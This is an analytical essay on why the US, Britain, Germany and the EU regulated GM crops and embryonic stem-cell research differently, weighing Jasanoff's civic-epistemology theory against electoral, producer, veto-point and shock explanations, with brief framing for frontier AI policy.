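# Why countries regulate the same risky technology differently, and what that means for frontier AI

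## The question, the terms and five explanations

Genetically modified maize, which carries genes that scientists inserted in a laboratory, is an ordinary crop in the United States and almost absent from European fields. American farmers planted 95.3 million acres of maize in 2026, and 92% of it, or about 35 million hectares, was genetically modified, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026). The European Union (EU) grew 70,317 hectares of genetically modified maize in 2024, nearly all in Spain and the rest in Portugal, according to the French food safety agency Anses in its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026).

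The science explains little of the gap. In June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, cleared two maize products and a soybean for food and feed after the EU's food safety authority had judged them as safe as conventional crops, as the Swiss university ZHAW reported in *Commission authorises and renews use of three safe genetically modified crops* (2026). The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine likewise found no substantiated evidence that genetically modified crops carry different risks to human health, a finding that Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth cite in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*. Some questions remain open, but they are too small to explain the difference between 92% and nearly nothing. For example, Anses wants closer monitoring of teosinte, a wild relative of maize now present in Spain, because it can cross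 with the modified crop and pick up the inserted gene.

Governments have also adopted different rules for research on human embryos and, more recently, for artificial intelligence (AI). Why do the rules differ when countries share the same science? How long does public opposition to a technology last? When one country restricts a technology, does the work slow down or move elsewhere?

### The terms

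A genetically modified (GM) crop is one whose genes breeders have altered by genetic engineering. Two traits dominate in American maize. One lets the plant survive a herbicide that kills the weeds around it. The other comes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, and makes the plant produce a protein that kills certain insects. Bt maize grew from about 8% of American maize acreage in 1997 to 87% in 2025, according to USDA's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption*. Both traits rely on transgenesis, the transfer of a gene from another organism. Gene editing, a newer family of methods, changes a plant's DNA at a chosen spot and need not leave a foreign gene behind. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, repeat a comparison of the editing tool CRISPR to a "surgical scalpel" and transgenesis to a "blacksmith's hammer".

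Precaution means restricting an activity before there is proof that it does harm. A rule is more precautionary the earlier it applies and the stricter it is, so a warning label is mild precaution and a ban before the first sale is strong. The precautionary principle is the doctrine that governments may, or should, do this, though the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) found no universally accepted definition of it. Governments agreed to a modest version in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" where serious or irreversible damage threatens. This version does not require any particular rule.

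The EU's version is more elaborate. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials first identify a potentially dangerous effect, then evaluate the evidence as fully as they can, and apply the principle only if the risk remains too uncertain to determine. They must weigh the costs of acting against the costs of not acting, keep any measure proportionate, and leave it open to review as the science develops. A measure may also shift the burden of proof to the producer. The Commission expressly denied seeking zero risk. Lubieniechi and colleagues, who criticize the EU's rules, nevertheless define precaution-based regulation as refusing approval unless regulators can guarantee that the risk is zero. The dispute over the principle is therefore partly about what it means and partly about whether European governments follow the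 Commission's version in practice.

A regulator deciding on incomplete evidence can make two errors, banning a harmless product or allowing a harmful one. Let *p* be the probability that a product is harmful, *H* the loss from allowing it if it is harmful, and *B* the benefit lost by banning it if it is harmless. Allowing the product has an expected loss of *pH* and banning it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*, so a ban has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). If *H* equals *B*, a ban makes sense only when the product is more likely than not to be harmful. If *H* is nine times *B*, a ban makes sense when the probability of harm is above one in ten.

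Two governments can thus agree on *p* and still adopt opposite rules, because they put different values on *H* and *B*. Experiments can't settle those values, and the Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "eminently political". The formula doesn't account for evidence that may arrive while a government waits, or for harms that can't be undone. The two errors also differ in visibility, since people injured by a product can complain, while people who would have benefited from a banned one seldom know it.

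Product-based regulation depends on a product's properties and uses, while process-based regulation depends on the technique used to make it. The United States chose the product-based approach in 1986, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy concluded in its *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* that existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests would mostly suffice for the products of genetic engineering. The policy was based on the assumption that the process itself posed no special risks, according to the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Guide to U.S. Regulation of Genetically Modified Food and Agricultural Biotechnology Products*. In the EU, however, the use of genetic engineering triggers a special assessment.

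Each system considers both the product and how it was made. Under the American framework of 1986, an engineered organism needed an Agriculture Department permit if it contained genetic material from a plant pest, so the rule depended partly on how engineers built the organism. The EU moved toward judging the product in June 2026, with a law that exempts some gene-edited plants from the GM rules. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), these plants have a limited number of changes, of a kind that conventional breeding could also have produced. Edited plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide stay under the GM rules even if they meet that test.

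Civic epistemology is a term from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics. *Civic Epistemologies* defines it as the "stylized, culturally specific ways" in which a public expects the state to produce knowledge, test it and use it in decisions. One example is the American procedure of notice and comment. The White House printed its 1986 biotechnology policy in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and gave anyone until August 25 to send in objections. People used to challenging officials on the record may distrust a ruling by a closed panel of eminent scientists, while people elsewhere might find it credible because of the panel members' standing.

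Backlash is organised public opposition strong enough to change what firms or governments do. A hostile opinion poll is not enough, and firms may retreat from a technology even where polls show little hostility. Guerrero (2025) reports in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, a USDA study of Spain, that most food manufacturers there have dropped GM ingredients to avoid having to label them, although surveys find limited concern about GM products. A moratorium is a temporary halt to approvals or construction. Legislators may declare one in law, or officials may stop granting approvals.

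Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Developers build these models through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running continuously for 100 days, perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. In the vocabulary of GM crops, this is a process-based trigger, since it depends on how developers made the model. Its defenders see training compute as a stand-in for what the model can do, which is a property of the product. It also has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training begins.

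Displacement is the movement of research, production or investment to another jurisdiction because one has restricted it. This is an old worry, and governments at Rio also undertook to discourage the relocation of seriously harmful activities from one state to another. Displacement is harder to demonstrate than to assert, because a fall in research at home may mean only that the work stopped. The evidence has to include a rise elsewhere and some reason to link the two. The opposite effect is the spread of restriction, in which one jurisdiction's limits lead others, or firms selling into it, to hold back too. Lubieniechi and colleagues argue that the EU's crop rules had both effects, driving away investment and holding back GM crops in Africa and Asia. Both effects bear on a unilateral pause, in which one country halts frontier AI development while others remain free to continue.

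### Five explanations of why rules differ

Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, showed that Europe was more cautious than the United States about some risks and less cautious about others. The EU was stricter about growth hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about donated blood that might carry mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that can pass to people. Some differences also reflect local conditions. Spanish farmers grow Bt maize mainly in the Ebro basin, where the corn borer, the insect it kills, is endemic. A country without the borer has less to gain from the crop. There are five competing explanations for the remaining differences.

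The first explanation is that countries have different habits of public reasoning. Jasanoff developed this idea by comparing the United States, Britain and Germany. She would expect the same evidence to persuade one public but not another. This argument can easily become circular if the only evidence of a national habit is the rule it is meant to explain, so there must also be evidence of the habit in other controversies.

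The public can also influence rules more directly, through elections. Politicians restrict a technology when voters fear it and a party stands to win or lose seats over it. Such public pressure plays a large part in the political scientist David Vogel's theory of why Europe and the United States diverged. The intensity of opinion matters as much as its direction, because a mildly hostile majority that votes on other issues gives a government little reason to act.

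Producers have an interest in how a technology is regulated. A June 1986 White House statement, now in the Reagan Library, described biotechnology as a future "major industrial force" and announced a policy meant to avoid impeding "an infant industry". Spain's livestock industry, which depends on imported GM soybeans and maize, strongly supports the technology. Producers can also gain from strict rules that keep out foreign competitors, and the European Commission warned in 2000 that governments might use the precautionary principle as disguised protectionism.

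Institutions may matter more than anyone's preferences. A veto point is a stage at which someone can block a decision, and more veto points make existing rules harder to change. Lubieniechi and colleagues describe how an EU application passes from a scientific panel to a vote of the 27 member states, where approval needs 55% of the states representing 65% of the population. They treat that majority as a condition of approval, but a deadlock can still end in approval. In March 2026 the states reached no qualified majority for or against four GM crops, and the Commission was then legally bound to approve them, as Fertilizer Daily reported in *EU clears four genetically engineered crops for import* (2026). Those approvals cover only import and processing. For cultivation, a 2015 directive let each government opt out, and nineteen did so to keep Bt maize out of all or part of their territory.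 In the United States, the decision to rely on existing laws made new restrictions harder to adopt, because opponents had to get a new law through Congress.

The last explanation is shocks, such as a scandal in one field that can discredit regulators in others. The European Commission (2000) conceded that recent events had undermined public confidence because decisions had lacked full scientific support and their legitimacy was in doubt. Lubieniechi and colleagues write that the EU at first followed the American example and allowed field trials of GM crops. They trace the shift away from this approach to a series of food safety failures in the late 1990s and to campaigns by environmental groups.

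| Explanation | What one would observe if it were right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of public reasoning | A country demands the same kind of proof for unrelated technologies, and goes on doing so under different governments | The country reasons one way about crops and another way about embryos or AI |
| Electoral politics | Rules change soon after opinion shifts, or after a party that campaigns on the issue gains power | Rules stay put through large swings in opinion and changes of government |
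| Producer interests | Rules are loose where domestic firms or farmers gain, and strict where the cost falls on foreign rivals | A government restricts a technology in which its own firms lead, over their objections |
| Veto points | Existing rules persist, whether strict or loose, until someone removes a veto or changes the default | Rules change quickly although many bodies could have blocked the change |
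| Shocks | Rules tighten within a few years of a scandal, first where it happened, and in neighbouring fields too | Rules tighten with no scandal before them, or a scandal passes without effect |

Some of these observations fit more than one explanation. If a food scandal frightens voters and a government then tightens its rules, either the shock or electoral pressure could be the cause, and the order of events does not show which. Better evidence comes after the fear fades, when the rules should loosen if they depend on votes but stay in place if veto points protect them.

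## GM crops in the United States, Britain and Germany

In the mid-1980s, regulators in the United States, Britain and Germany began regulating the same new crops with much the same science. By the end of 2004, American farmers were growing GM crops on tens of millions of acres under laws older than the technology. The British government had approved one crop and refused two others. The German parliament had passed a law that set up a national register of GM crops and made growers pay if they contaminated a neighbour's field.

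### The United States: old laws for new crops

The United States settled its approach to GM crops in 1986, about ten years before they went on general sale. Its Coordinated Framework left them to existing laws, on the premise that the technique itself posed no special risk. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) traces that premise to an early agreement between university molecular biologists and the companies that hoped to sell the products.

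The same companies wanted investors to see the new methods as revolutionary. One sentence in the Framework called the methods an extension of older ones and also promised "exciting innovation". Jasanoff finds this paradoxical, but the two ideas are compatible, since a more precise tool can make a familiar kind of product. Officials gave more weight to the precision of the new methods than to warnings about effects that nobody could yet foresee.

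The choice also left opponents with no new bill to debate, so they had few chances to ask whether the country wanted GM crops at all. They could comment on how an agency handled a particular product, or sue afterwards. By 2000, about five years after the first sales, the United States accounted for two thirds of the world's GM crop production and almost three quarters of the acreage.

### Britain: a cattle disease and a national debate

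British policy was also fairly permissive at first, although British experts worried more than American ones about planting GM crops on a large scale. Mad cow disease changed that policy. *Restoring reason* (Jasanoff, 2005) describes how cows began to stagger and die in the mid-1980s, and how the disease had affected 160,000 animals by 1996. The probable cause was feeding cattle ground meat and bone. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food was responsible for both farm output and food safety, and a public inquiry into the danger might have caused a panic and ruined the beef industry. Officials turned instead to a small panel of trusted experts under the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. What the panel learned about cattle feed alarmed its members, but they and the ministry assured the public that the risk to people was too small for concern.

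In March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had died of a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Several hundred thousand Britons seemed to be at risk. By the end of 2002 doctors had diagnosed 129 confirmed or probable cases, far fewer than people had feared. But the episode had cost the public sector £4 billion and led many people to stop believing official assurances about food.

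The Labour government elected in 1997 set up a public inquiry under a senior judge, Lord Phillips, who reported in 2000. Phillips found that the ministry's secrecy had held back both warnings and research. He also faulted the Southwood panel for wanting to protect babies from eating the brain and spinal cord of infected cattle that still looked healthy, but proposing nothing to protect anyone else. He named no villains because, he said, officials had acted in good faith. The government abolished the ministry and created the Food Standards Agency.

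GM food arrived in British shops during the same years, with the same kind of official assurance. After news reports of possible health hazards, many people turned away from it, and the government responded by consulting a wider range of people. It set up an Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission with a broad membership and, with the commission's help, held a national debate in 2003 called "GM Nation?". The debate's steering board reported that people were generally uneasy about GM crops and that few wanted farmers to grow them commercially soon. Anyone could take part, so the meetings drew people who already cared about the subject, and the findings can't be treated as a poll of the whole country.

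In March 2004 the British government approved its first GM crop, a maize that tolerates the weedkiller glufosinate ammonium, and turned down GM beet and oilseed rape. Farm-scale trials had found that the beet and oilseed rape left less food for wildlife than conventional crops did, while the maize left more. The government therefore judged each crop on the evidence about it, rather than letting the hostile debate alone settle the matter. The approval had little practical effect because Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks, judging the government's conditions too costly.

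### Germany: a register and a bill for damages

*Knowing things in common* (Eigi 2013) recounts that Germany's first law on GM organisms, the Genetic Engineering Law of 1990, required a public hearing before anyone could release one into the environment. The first hearing concerned a field of GM petunias. The researchers came prepared to discuss the experiment's scientific value and particular risks, but environmental activists wanted to ask whether anyone should be doing genetic engineering at all. The activists drew out the hearing, but the authorities still approved the petunias. Legislators dropped the requirement several years later because critics thought opponents had used the hearings mainly to obstruct.

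Jasanoff reports no outcry over GM crops in Germany to match the British one. In June 2004 the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a law that limited the land farmers could plant with GM crops, set up a register of GM fields, and made GM farmers pay damages to neighbours whose fields they contaminated. A farmer who sells grain as GM-free can lose that market if pollen drifts in from next door, and the register shows whom to claim against. The law thus moves the cost of contamination from the neighbour to the GM grower. Growers will plant only if the expected gain exceeds the expected damages, so a strict enough liability rule can deter them from planting a legal crop.

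In May 2004, a month before the vote, vandals destroyed a GM research plot in the German state of Saxony-Anhalt. The authorities then revealed that GM maize was growing secretly on 29 plots around the country.

### Six dimensions of civic epistemology

Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) explains these differences by what each public expects when officials claim to know something. She calls these expectations civic epistemology and divides them into six dimensions. She describes the American style as contentious, the British as communitarian and the German as consensus-seeking. The table phrases each dimension as a question and gives each country's answer.

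| Dimension | United States | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation: who helps to make public knowledge? | Rival interests, each with its own evidence | People with a record of public service | Organised groups, through their institutions |
| Accountability: why believe those who decide? | People start from distrust and rely on the courts | People trust known and tested individuals | People trust the office or role a person holds |
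| Demonstration: what shows that a claim is sound? | Trying things out, and open contests between experts | Facts that any sensible person could observe | The reasoning of qualified experts |
| Objectivity: what makes a decision look unbiased? | Numbers and formal analysis | Consultation and agreement | Negotiation among all relevant viewpoints |
| Expertise: what makes someone an expert? | Professional skill and standing | Experience and judgment | Training and skill, backed by an institution |
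| Visibility: how open are expert bodies? | Open | It varies | Closed, once they are set up |

The American entries all stem from the way courts settle disputes. Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, describes a public that expects interested parties to bring their own evidence and expects the truth to emerge when they attack each other's. Officials who know that opponents may sue them prefer methods that look impersonal. This helps explain the American attachment to quantitative risk assessment, which estimates in numbers how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

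British public life has long relied on "the great and the good", people whose service has earned them the right to judge for everyone. Germans look instead at who sits on the committee. Jasanoff (2005), in *Judgment Under Siege*, describes German expert bodies as small copies of the society with a stake in the question, often with a membership that legislators specify in detail. Straßheim (2024), in *Civic Epistemologies and comparative analysis*, quotes her contrast between an American ideal of objectivity as a "view from nowhere" and a German one that embraces "views from everywhere".

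Each arrangement has its own weakness. Americans regularly accuse experts of serving a political interest, because they expect science to be pure. In Britain a small group of well-meaning people can be wrong together, as the Southwood panel was. A German committee that already represents every recognised viewpoint has no obvious place for citizens with different questions, and the petunia hearings drew such citizens.

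In her 2005 paper on the three democracies, Jasanoff discusses habits of proof and then styles of regulation, which she lists in a table of "national strategies of normalization". Normalization here means finding a settled place for something new. She calls the new things "monsters" because they cross accepted boundaries of nature or society, as a plant with a bacterium's gene does.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
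|---|---|---|---|
| "Monsters" | Encouraged | Permitted | Forbidden |
| What regulates innovation | The market | Experts | The law |
| Norms | Decentralised | Centralised | Centralised |
| How controversies end | One side takes all | By consensus | By reasoning from principle |
| Who holds decision-makers to account | The courts | Parliament and the administration | The legislature |

Jasanoff calls the American approach "market-regulated", meaning that firms may try things out, buyers choose among the results, and courts deal with complaints afterwards. American agencies still reviewed GM crops. Britain and Germany let innovation go ahead only within a framework that parliament has laid down first. British law leaves doubtful cases to expert bodies, while German law tries to leave no doubtful cases.

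### How a habit of reasoning becomes a rule

The theory starts from the claim that evidence can't settle whether a GM plant is a familiar thing or a new kind of thing. A laboratory can show that a maize plant makes one extra protein, but not whether the plant is still an ordinary variety or needs a law of its own. A country's habits determine whose answer the public will accept, and on what kind of proof. That answer puts the plant in a legal category, which determines which agency regulates it, who has the burden of proof and how people can complain. The rule lasts as long as the public accepts the proof behind it.

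In the United States, expertise rests on professional standing, so molecular biologists' view of their own technique carried great weight. If genetic engineering was an ordinary technique, only its products mattered, and existing agencies already regulated those. Objectors therefore needed evidence against a particular crop, because the government had already ruled out general doubts about genetic engineering as grounds for new law.

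The British public relied on the judgment of trusted people, which leads to permissive rules for as long as that trust lasts. After 1996, experts' assurances no longer made GM crops seem familiar. The government had to rebuild the way it judged the crops before it could decide anything, and it did so with a broader commission, a public debate and trials in ordinary fields. Approving crops one at a time, based on evidence from those trials, suited a public that wanted to see the facts for itself.

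On this account, Germans look to the law to keep order, so they see an unrecorded GM field first as a gap in the law and then as a danger to health. Parliament closed that gap with a register of where the crops are grown and a liability rule that settles in advance who pays when they spread.

Britain and Germany both belonged to the EU, whose 1990 directives on biotechnology were already process-based, so some of what Jasanoff describes as national was EU law. The two countries differed in what each government added to that law, and in how the public received the crops during the several years when Europe stopped approving new ones.

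### Ignorance and fear as rival explanations

Eigi reports Jasanoff's argument that individual ignorance can't explain why whole publics react differently to GM crops from one country to the next. Jasanoff was replying to the view, common among scientists and officials, that opposition comes from ignorance, which questionnaires can measure and better information can reduce. In her work on climate change, she also writes that public understanding of science does not differ glaringly between the United States and other Western countries, though this is indirect evidence about GM crops. The British case is stronger evidence, because people there lost faith in official assurances after learning that the experts had been wrong about beef and had hidden their own doubts.

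A general dislike of risk doesn't explain the differences any better. Jasanoff (2002) points out in *Citizens at Risk* that Americans worry about minute amounts of chemicals in food but are relatively untroubled by biotechnology. In the 1970s, American agencies were very cautious about substances that cause cancer. They assumed that no dose was safe, that effects at high doses could be projected in a straight line down to low ones, and that people were as sensitive as the most sensitive laboratory animal. Britain, meanwhile, had a history of tolerating pollution, according to the Progress Educational Trust's review of *Designs on Nature*. This fits Wiener and Rogers's finding that neither the United States nor Europe is more cautious across the board.

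The chemicals also create a difficulty for Jasanoff's account. The United States adopted strict rules for chemicals in 1976 and loose ones for crops in 1986, though American habits of proof were presumably much the same in both years. Both supporters and opponents of strict rules can use numbers and lawsuits to make their case.

### Could the theory have predicted the rules?

Jasanoff can answer the charge of circularity with evidence from other controversies, most of it about climate change. After hackers published emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in 2009, a House of Commons committee examined whether the scientists had behaved honestly, but did not assess their science. It cleared the individuals and blamed sloppy institutional practices, much as Phillips had done over beef. Germany dealt with climate through a parliamentary commission of politicians and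 scientists. Its 1990 report called for a 30% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and almost nobody in public life disputed the science. In the United States, rival experts argued for years, until the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that the Environmental Protection Agency had to explain why it had not regulated greenhouse gases.

These cases support the claim that the habits exist, but they don't show that a habit determines what a rule permits. The American habit of open conflict between experts produced a long public fight over climate but very little fighting over crops. This may be because a rich industry paid for the dissent on climate, while the industry behind GM crops agreed with the leading scientists. Jasanoff finds oil money an incomplete explanation for the climate dispute, because corporations spread their messages in every country but won powerful supporters mainly in the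 United States.

The sequence of events in Britain is harder to explain with the theory. Policy there was fairly permissive before 1996 and strict afterwards, but Jasanoff herself holds that the reforms after mad cow disease left core British beliefs about trust and public knowledge in place. Beliefs that stayed the same can't explain why policy changed. The mad cow crisis explains why Britain tightened its rules when it did, though the beliefs may still explain how the government responded, with a judge's inquiry into the facts and a search for advisers the public would believe.

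The categories also do little to predict outcomes. "Expert-regulated innovation" describes Britain equally well whether its experts approve a crop or refuse it. In 1986 an observer might have used the theory to predict who would make the decisions and what kind of proof they would need, which is worth knowing, but hardly whether they would approve the crops. Where the theory does imply a ranking of the three countries, that ranking fits the history of GM crops badly. In Jasanoff's table, Germany forbids what Britain permits, yet in the same paper she describes Britain as the most reluctant of the three to accept GM crops, with Germany somewhere between Britain and the United States. The Progress Educational Trust's reviewer goes further and groups Germany with the United States as a country that accepts GM food. The German outcome can't be a strict test of the theory if informed readers disagree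 about what it was.

Jasanoff also treats President George W. Bush's limits on stem-cell research as an exception to the American pattern. She attributes them to his need to hold an electoral coalition together. That may well be right, but a theory is hard to refute when its exceptions are put down to a rival explanation.

### What reviewers and rivals add

Electoral politics can also explain the German law of 2004. The Greens, who had campaigned against GM crops, had been in the governing coalition since 1998. One of their leaders, Renate Künast, had been agriculture minister since 2001, when she was appointed soon after mad cow disease was found in German cattle. But later governments without the Greens kept the register and the liability rule. That may reflect a lasting national preference for legal clarity, or few politicians may have seen any advantage in reopening the law.

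*Regulatory diversity*, Erik Millstone's 2006 review in Issues in Science and Technology, is the most useful review for judging the theory. Millstone admired the book but described a mechanism that has little to do with habits of reasoning. European manufacturers used GM ingredients, and shops stocked the products, until the EU required labels in 1997. Shoppers could then identify GM food and began to refuse it, so retailers stopped selling it and manufacturers had to find other ingredients. American shoppers had no such labels. A US Food and Drug Administration survey, which the Clinton administration never published, found that about 74% of Americans wanted them. In another survey, in 2000, 57% said a GM label would make them less likely to buy a product.

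People often keep buying things they tell pollsters they will avoid, so the 57% probably overstates the effect. Even so, Americans may have accepted GM food less because they trusted science than because the packets carried no label to object to. This qualifies the theory more than it refutes it, because the lack of labels was itself a decision. In the American framing Jasanoff describes, only the product is relevant, and a government that takes this view has no reason to label the process.

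Millstone also mentions, as the book does not, that biotechnology companies themselves asked the EU to revise its 1990 directive on releasing GM organisms. They expected looser rules, but the rules adopted in 2001 were much tighter. Producers prompted the revision but plainly did not control its outcome.

Other critics objected to the whole method. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, cites a review by Christopher Hamlin for the complaint that scholars in Jasanoff's field welcome social explanations and dismiss appeals to science or to material causes. The complaint has some merit here. American companies were among the first to develop GM crops, and American farmers had vast areas of maize and soybeans on which to plant them, so both stood to lose more from a strict rule. Comparing habits of proof leaves out these stakes. Business interests also helped shape some of the habits themselves.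 According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Back from the Brink*, business groups that feared the government's monopoly on expert information pressed for the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which opened American rule-making to public view.

Another worry is that civic epistemology treats whatever a nation believes as knowledge. Eigi answers it with the philosopher Helen Longino's four conditions under which a community's discussion can produce objective knowledge: public places for criticism, some shared standards, a willingness to respond to criticism, and roughly equal intellectual authority among participants. The petunia hearings provided a place for criticism and obliged the researchers to respond to it, but they failed because the two sides shared no standard for what counted as a relevant question. These conditions give grounds for judging that a country's way of knowing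 worked badly in a particular case, which Jasanoff's descriptive scheme does not supply.

At a seminar described in the STEPS Centre's *Science, Knowledge, Power & Politics*, Jasanoff was more tentative than her tables suggest. She said that she was not trying to label the three countries, and she left open how to treat variation within a country and how many civic epistemologies there are. Variation within a country matters for GM crops because American organic farmers and maize growers share a political culture but want different rules.

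Sudall also asks why anyone should compare countries if their approaches can't be transferred. Jasanoff agrees that a nation can't import another's political forms, but thinks comparison is worthwhile because it makes people aware of alternatives. Her theory also implies that the credibility of a safety approval depends partly on its audience. An American agency's clearance of a crop, however careful, could not by itself reassure British shoppers who had stopped believing their own government's experts.

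## Embryo and stem-cell research in the same three countries

Britain hesitated over GM crops but has licensed research on human embryos since 1990. The United States welcomed the crops but limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells in 2001. Germany made it a crime to create or destroy an embryo for research, yet in 2002 its parliament let scientists import stem cells that laboratories abroad had made by destroying embryos.

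Embryonic stem cells come from embryos a few days old and can develop into almost any kind of cell in the body. Around 2000, many biologists hoped to use them to repair damaged hearts, brains and nerves. Extracting the cells destroys the embryo, but the cells keep multiplying in the laboratory as a "line", so one embryo can supply many laboratories for decades. A country can therefore forbid the destruction of embryos and still use cells from embryos already destroyed elsewhere.

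### The rules in 2005

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, made most of these questions urgent because it puts living embryos in clinics and laboratories. By 2005 the three countries had answered them as follows.

| | Britain | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on embryos | Legal up to 14 days, with a licence | No federal ban, but no federal money | A crime |
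| Research on embryonic stem cells | Legal | Federal money only for lines that existed by August 2001 | Legal only with a permit and imported lines from before 2002 |
| Genetic tests on IVF embryos | Subject to the national regulator | Each clinic's decision | Illegal |
| Surrogacy | Legal, but contracts are unenforceable and advertising is a crime | A matter for each state; California's courts favour the couple who arranged the birth | Illegal |

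The British limit came from a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. Parliament put it into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. Research must stop after 14 days, or sooner if the embryo develops a primitive streak, a thickened line of cells that marks out its left and right, front and back. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary but wanted a limit that anyone could check, since "everyone can count up to 14". The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses every IVF clinic and embryo laboratory in the country.

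The United States had no such authority and no such limit. Since 1996 Congress had refused to fund research that destroys embryos, so President George W. Bush only had to decide whether to fund research on cells that others had extracted. In August 2001 he approved funding for research on existing stem-cell lines, which turned out to be far fewer than his administration had thought. Companies, and universities using private money, could continue their research as before.

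Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 required doctors to create only as many embryos as they would implant, and never more than three. The aim was to prevent spare embryos, and so any dispute over what to do with them. The Stem Cell Act of 2002 added the import rule. Because imported lines had to date from before 1 January 2002, no foreign laboratory could have destroyed an embryo to meet German demand.

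Bush and the German parliament both set a cut-off date in the past, for much the same reason. But the German rule applied to every scientist in the country, who could be prosecuted for breaking it, while Bush's applied only to those who wanted federal money.

### One way of deciding, different verdicts

Jasanoff argues that each country handled embryos much as it had handled crops, through the market, expert bodies or statute. Each approach can produce loose rules for one technology and strict rules for another.

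Britain fits this reading well. Mad cow disease had discredited the experts who vouched for food safety, but the HFEA had suffered no such failure. Jasanoff wrote in 2005 that public faith in it had not eroded, even though scientists were making embryos by methods that Parliament had not foreseen in 1990. The HFEA also had an easier job than the old agriculture ministry, because it did not have to promote an industry as well as regulate.

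Benefits could explain the British contrast between embryo research and GM maize just as well as trust could. Weedkiller-resistant maize offered shoppers no noticeable benefit, while embryo research offered better fertility treatment and perhaps cures. The British therefore had more to lose by wrongly banning embryo research than by wrongly banning GM maize. Because trust and benefits both favoured embryo research, the British case alone can't separate the two explanations.

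Germany is the most consistent of the three. Jasanoff writes that the Constitutional Court gives the embryo full human dignity from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. She also thinks the law reflects a lasting German anxiety about selecting human beings by their worth. German law tries to prevent both spare frozen embryos and unrecorded GM fields from existing.

The import rule looks less consistent, since it lets Germans benefit from acts that would be crimes in Germany. Jasanoff answers that Germany can't legislate for other nations but can avoid giving them a reason to do what it considers wrong. That argument holds only if the cut-off date stays fixed. In 2008 the Bundestag moved it to May 2007, which let scientists use lines that foreign laboratories had made after the original law passed. A foreign laboratory could reasonably conclude that the date might move again.

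### The awkward American case

Bush's limits do not fit easily with Jasanoff's account of the United States as a country that generally favours trying things out. Most polls showed that a majority of Americans disagreed with him. Senator Orrin Hatch and Ronald Reagan's widow Nancy, both Republicans, wanted looser rules. In May 2005 the House of Representatives voted 238 to 194 to fund research on embryos left over from IVF. The Senate passed the bill the following year, and Bush vetoed it.

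Jasanoff attributes the limits to electoral politics. She reconciles this with her theory by arguing that the market was still at work, since Bush was selling the language of "life" to anti-abortion voters. This metaphor explains little, because politicians everywhere court voters.

Her theory is better at explaining how far the limits could reach. A British government that wanted to stop stem-cell research could have changed one statute or instructed one regulator. Bush had no such statute or regulator, so he restricted federal funding. Electoral politics produced the restriction, but the loose, decentralised American system left most of the field outside it.

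The theory also has implications for how long a rule lasts. In Jasanoff's view, Bush and the German constitution gave the embryo essentially the same status, but Bush did so by presidential decision, which the next president could undo. Barack Obama undid it in March 2009. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then opened a register of stem-cell lines that its grantees could use, and the register grew to 503 lines.

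In January 2026, under Donald Trump, the NIH stopped adding embryonic stem-cell lines to its registry while it reviewed whether scientists still needed embryonic cells (NIH, 2026). Researchers may still use the 503 existing lines, but may not use NIH money to extract cells from embryos. One day earlier, the agency had stopped funding research on fetal tissue from elective abortions, according to the *Washington Update* of FASEB, a federation of American biology societies. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, applauded the stem-cell review in its *Public Comment* (2026). The International Society for Stem Cell Research objected that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", as quoted in BioNews' *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*.

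That objection is sound for existing lines but weaker for new ones. A register that accepts new lines gives private laboratories some reason to make them, and the German cut-off was meant to remove that incentive.

Funding has tightened under two Republican presidents and loosened under a Democrat, as the electoral explanation predicts. The match is imperfect, because Trump kept Obama's stem-cell rules throughout his first term.

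The NIH gave scientific reasons for the pause. Applications for new lines had declined, and the agency had last approved a line in December 2023. Researchers were turning to induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones. But less than three months earlier, the German federal government had told parliament in a report that it was plainly wrong to think embryonic cells would soon serve mainly as a standard for checking reprogrammed ones (Bundesregierung, 2025). Worldwide, researchers began 15 clinical trials with embryonic cells in 2022 and 2023, and about twice as many with reprogrammed ones. These figures are compatible with both views, since the use of one method can grow faster without replacing the other.

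Each government also had reasons to see the evidence as it did. Under German law, scientists get permits only if they show that no other cells would work, so German officials see the projects that most need embryonic cells. The NIH answers to an administration many of whose supporters want the research to end.

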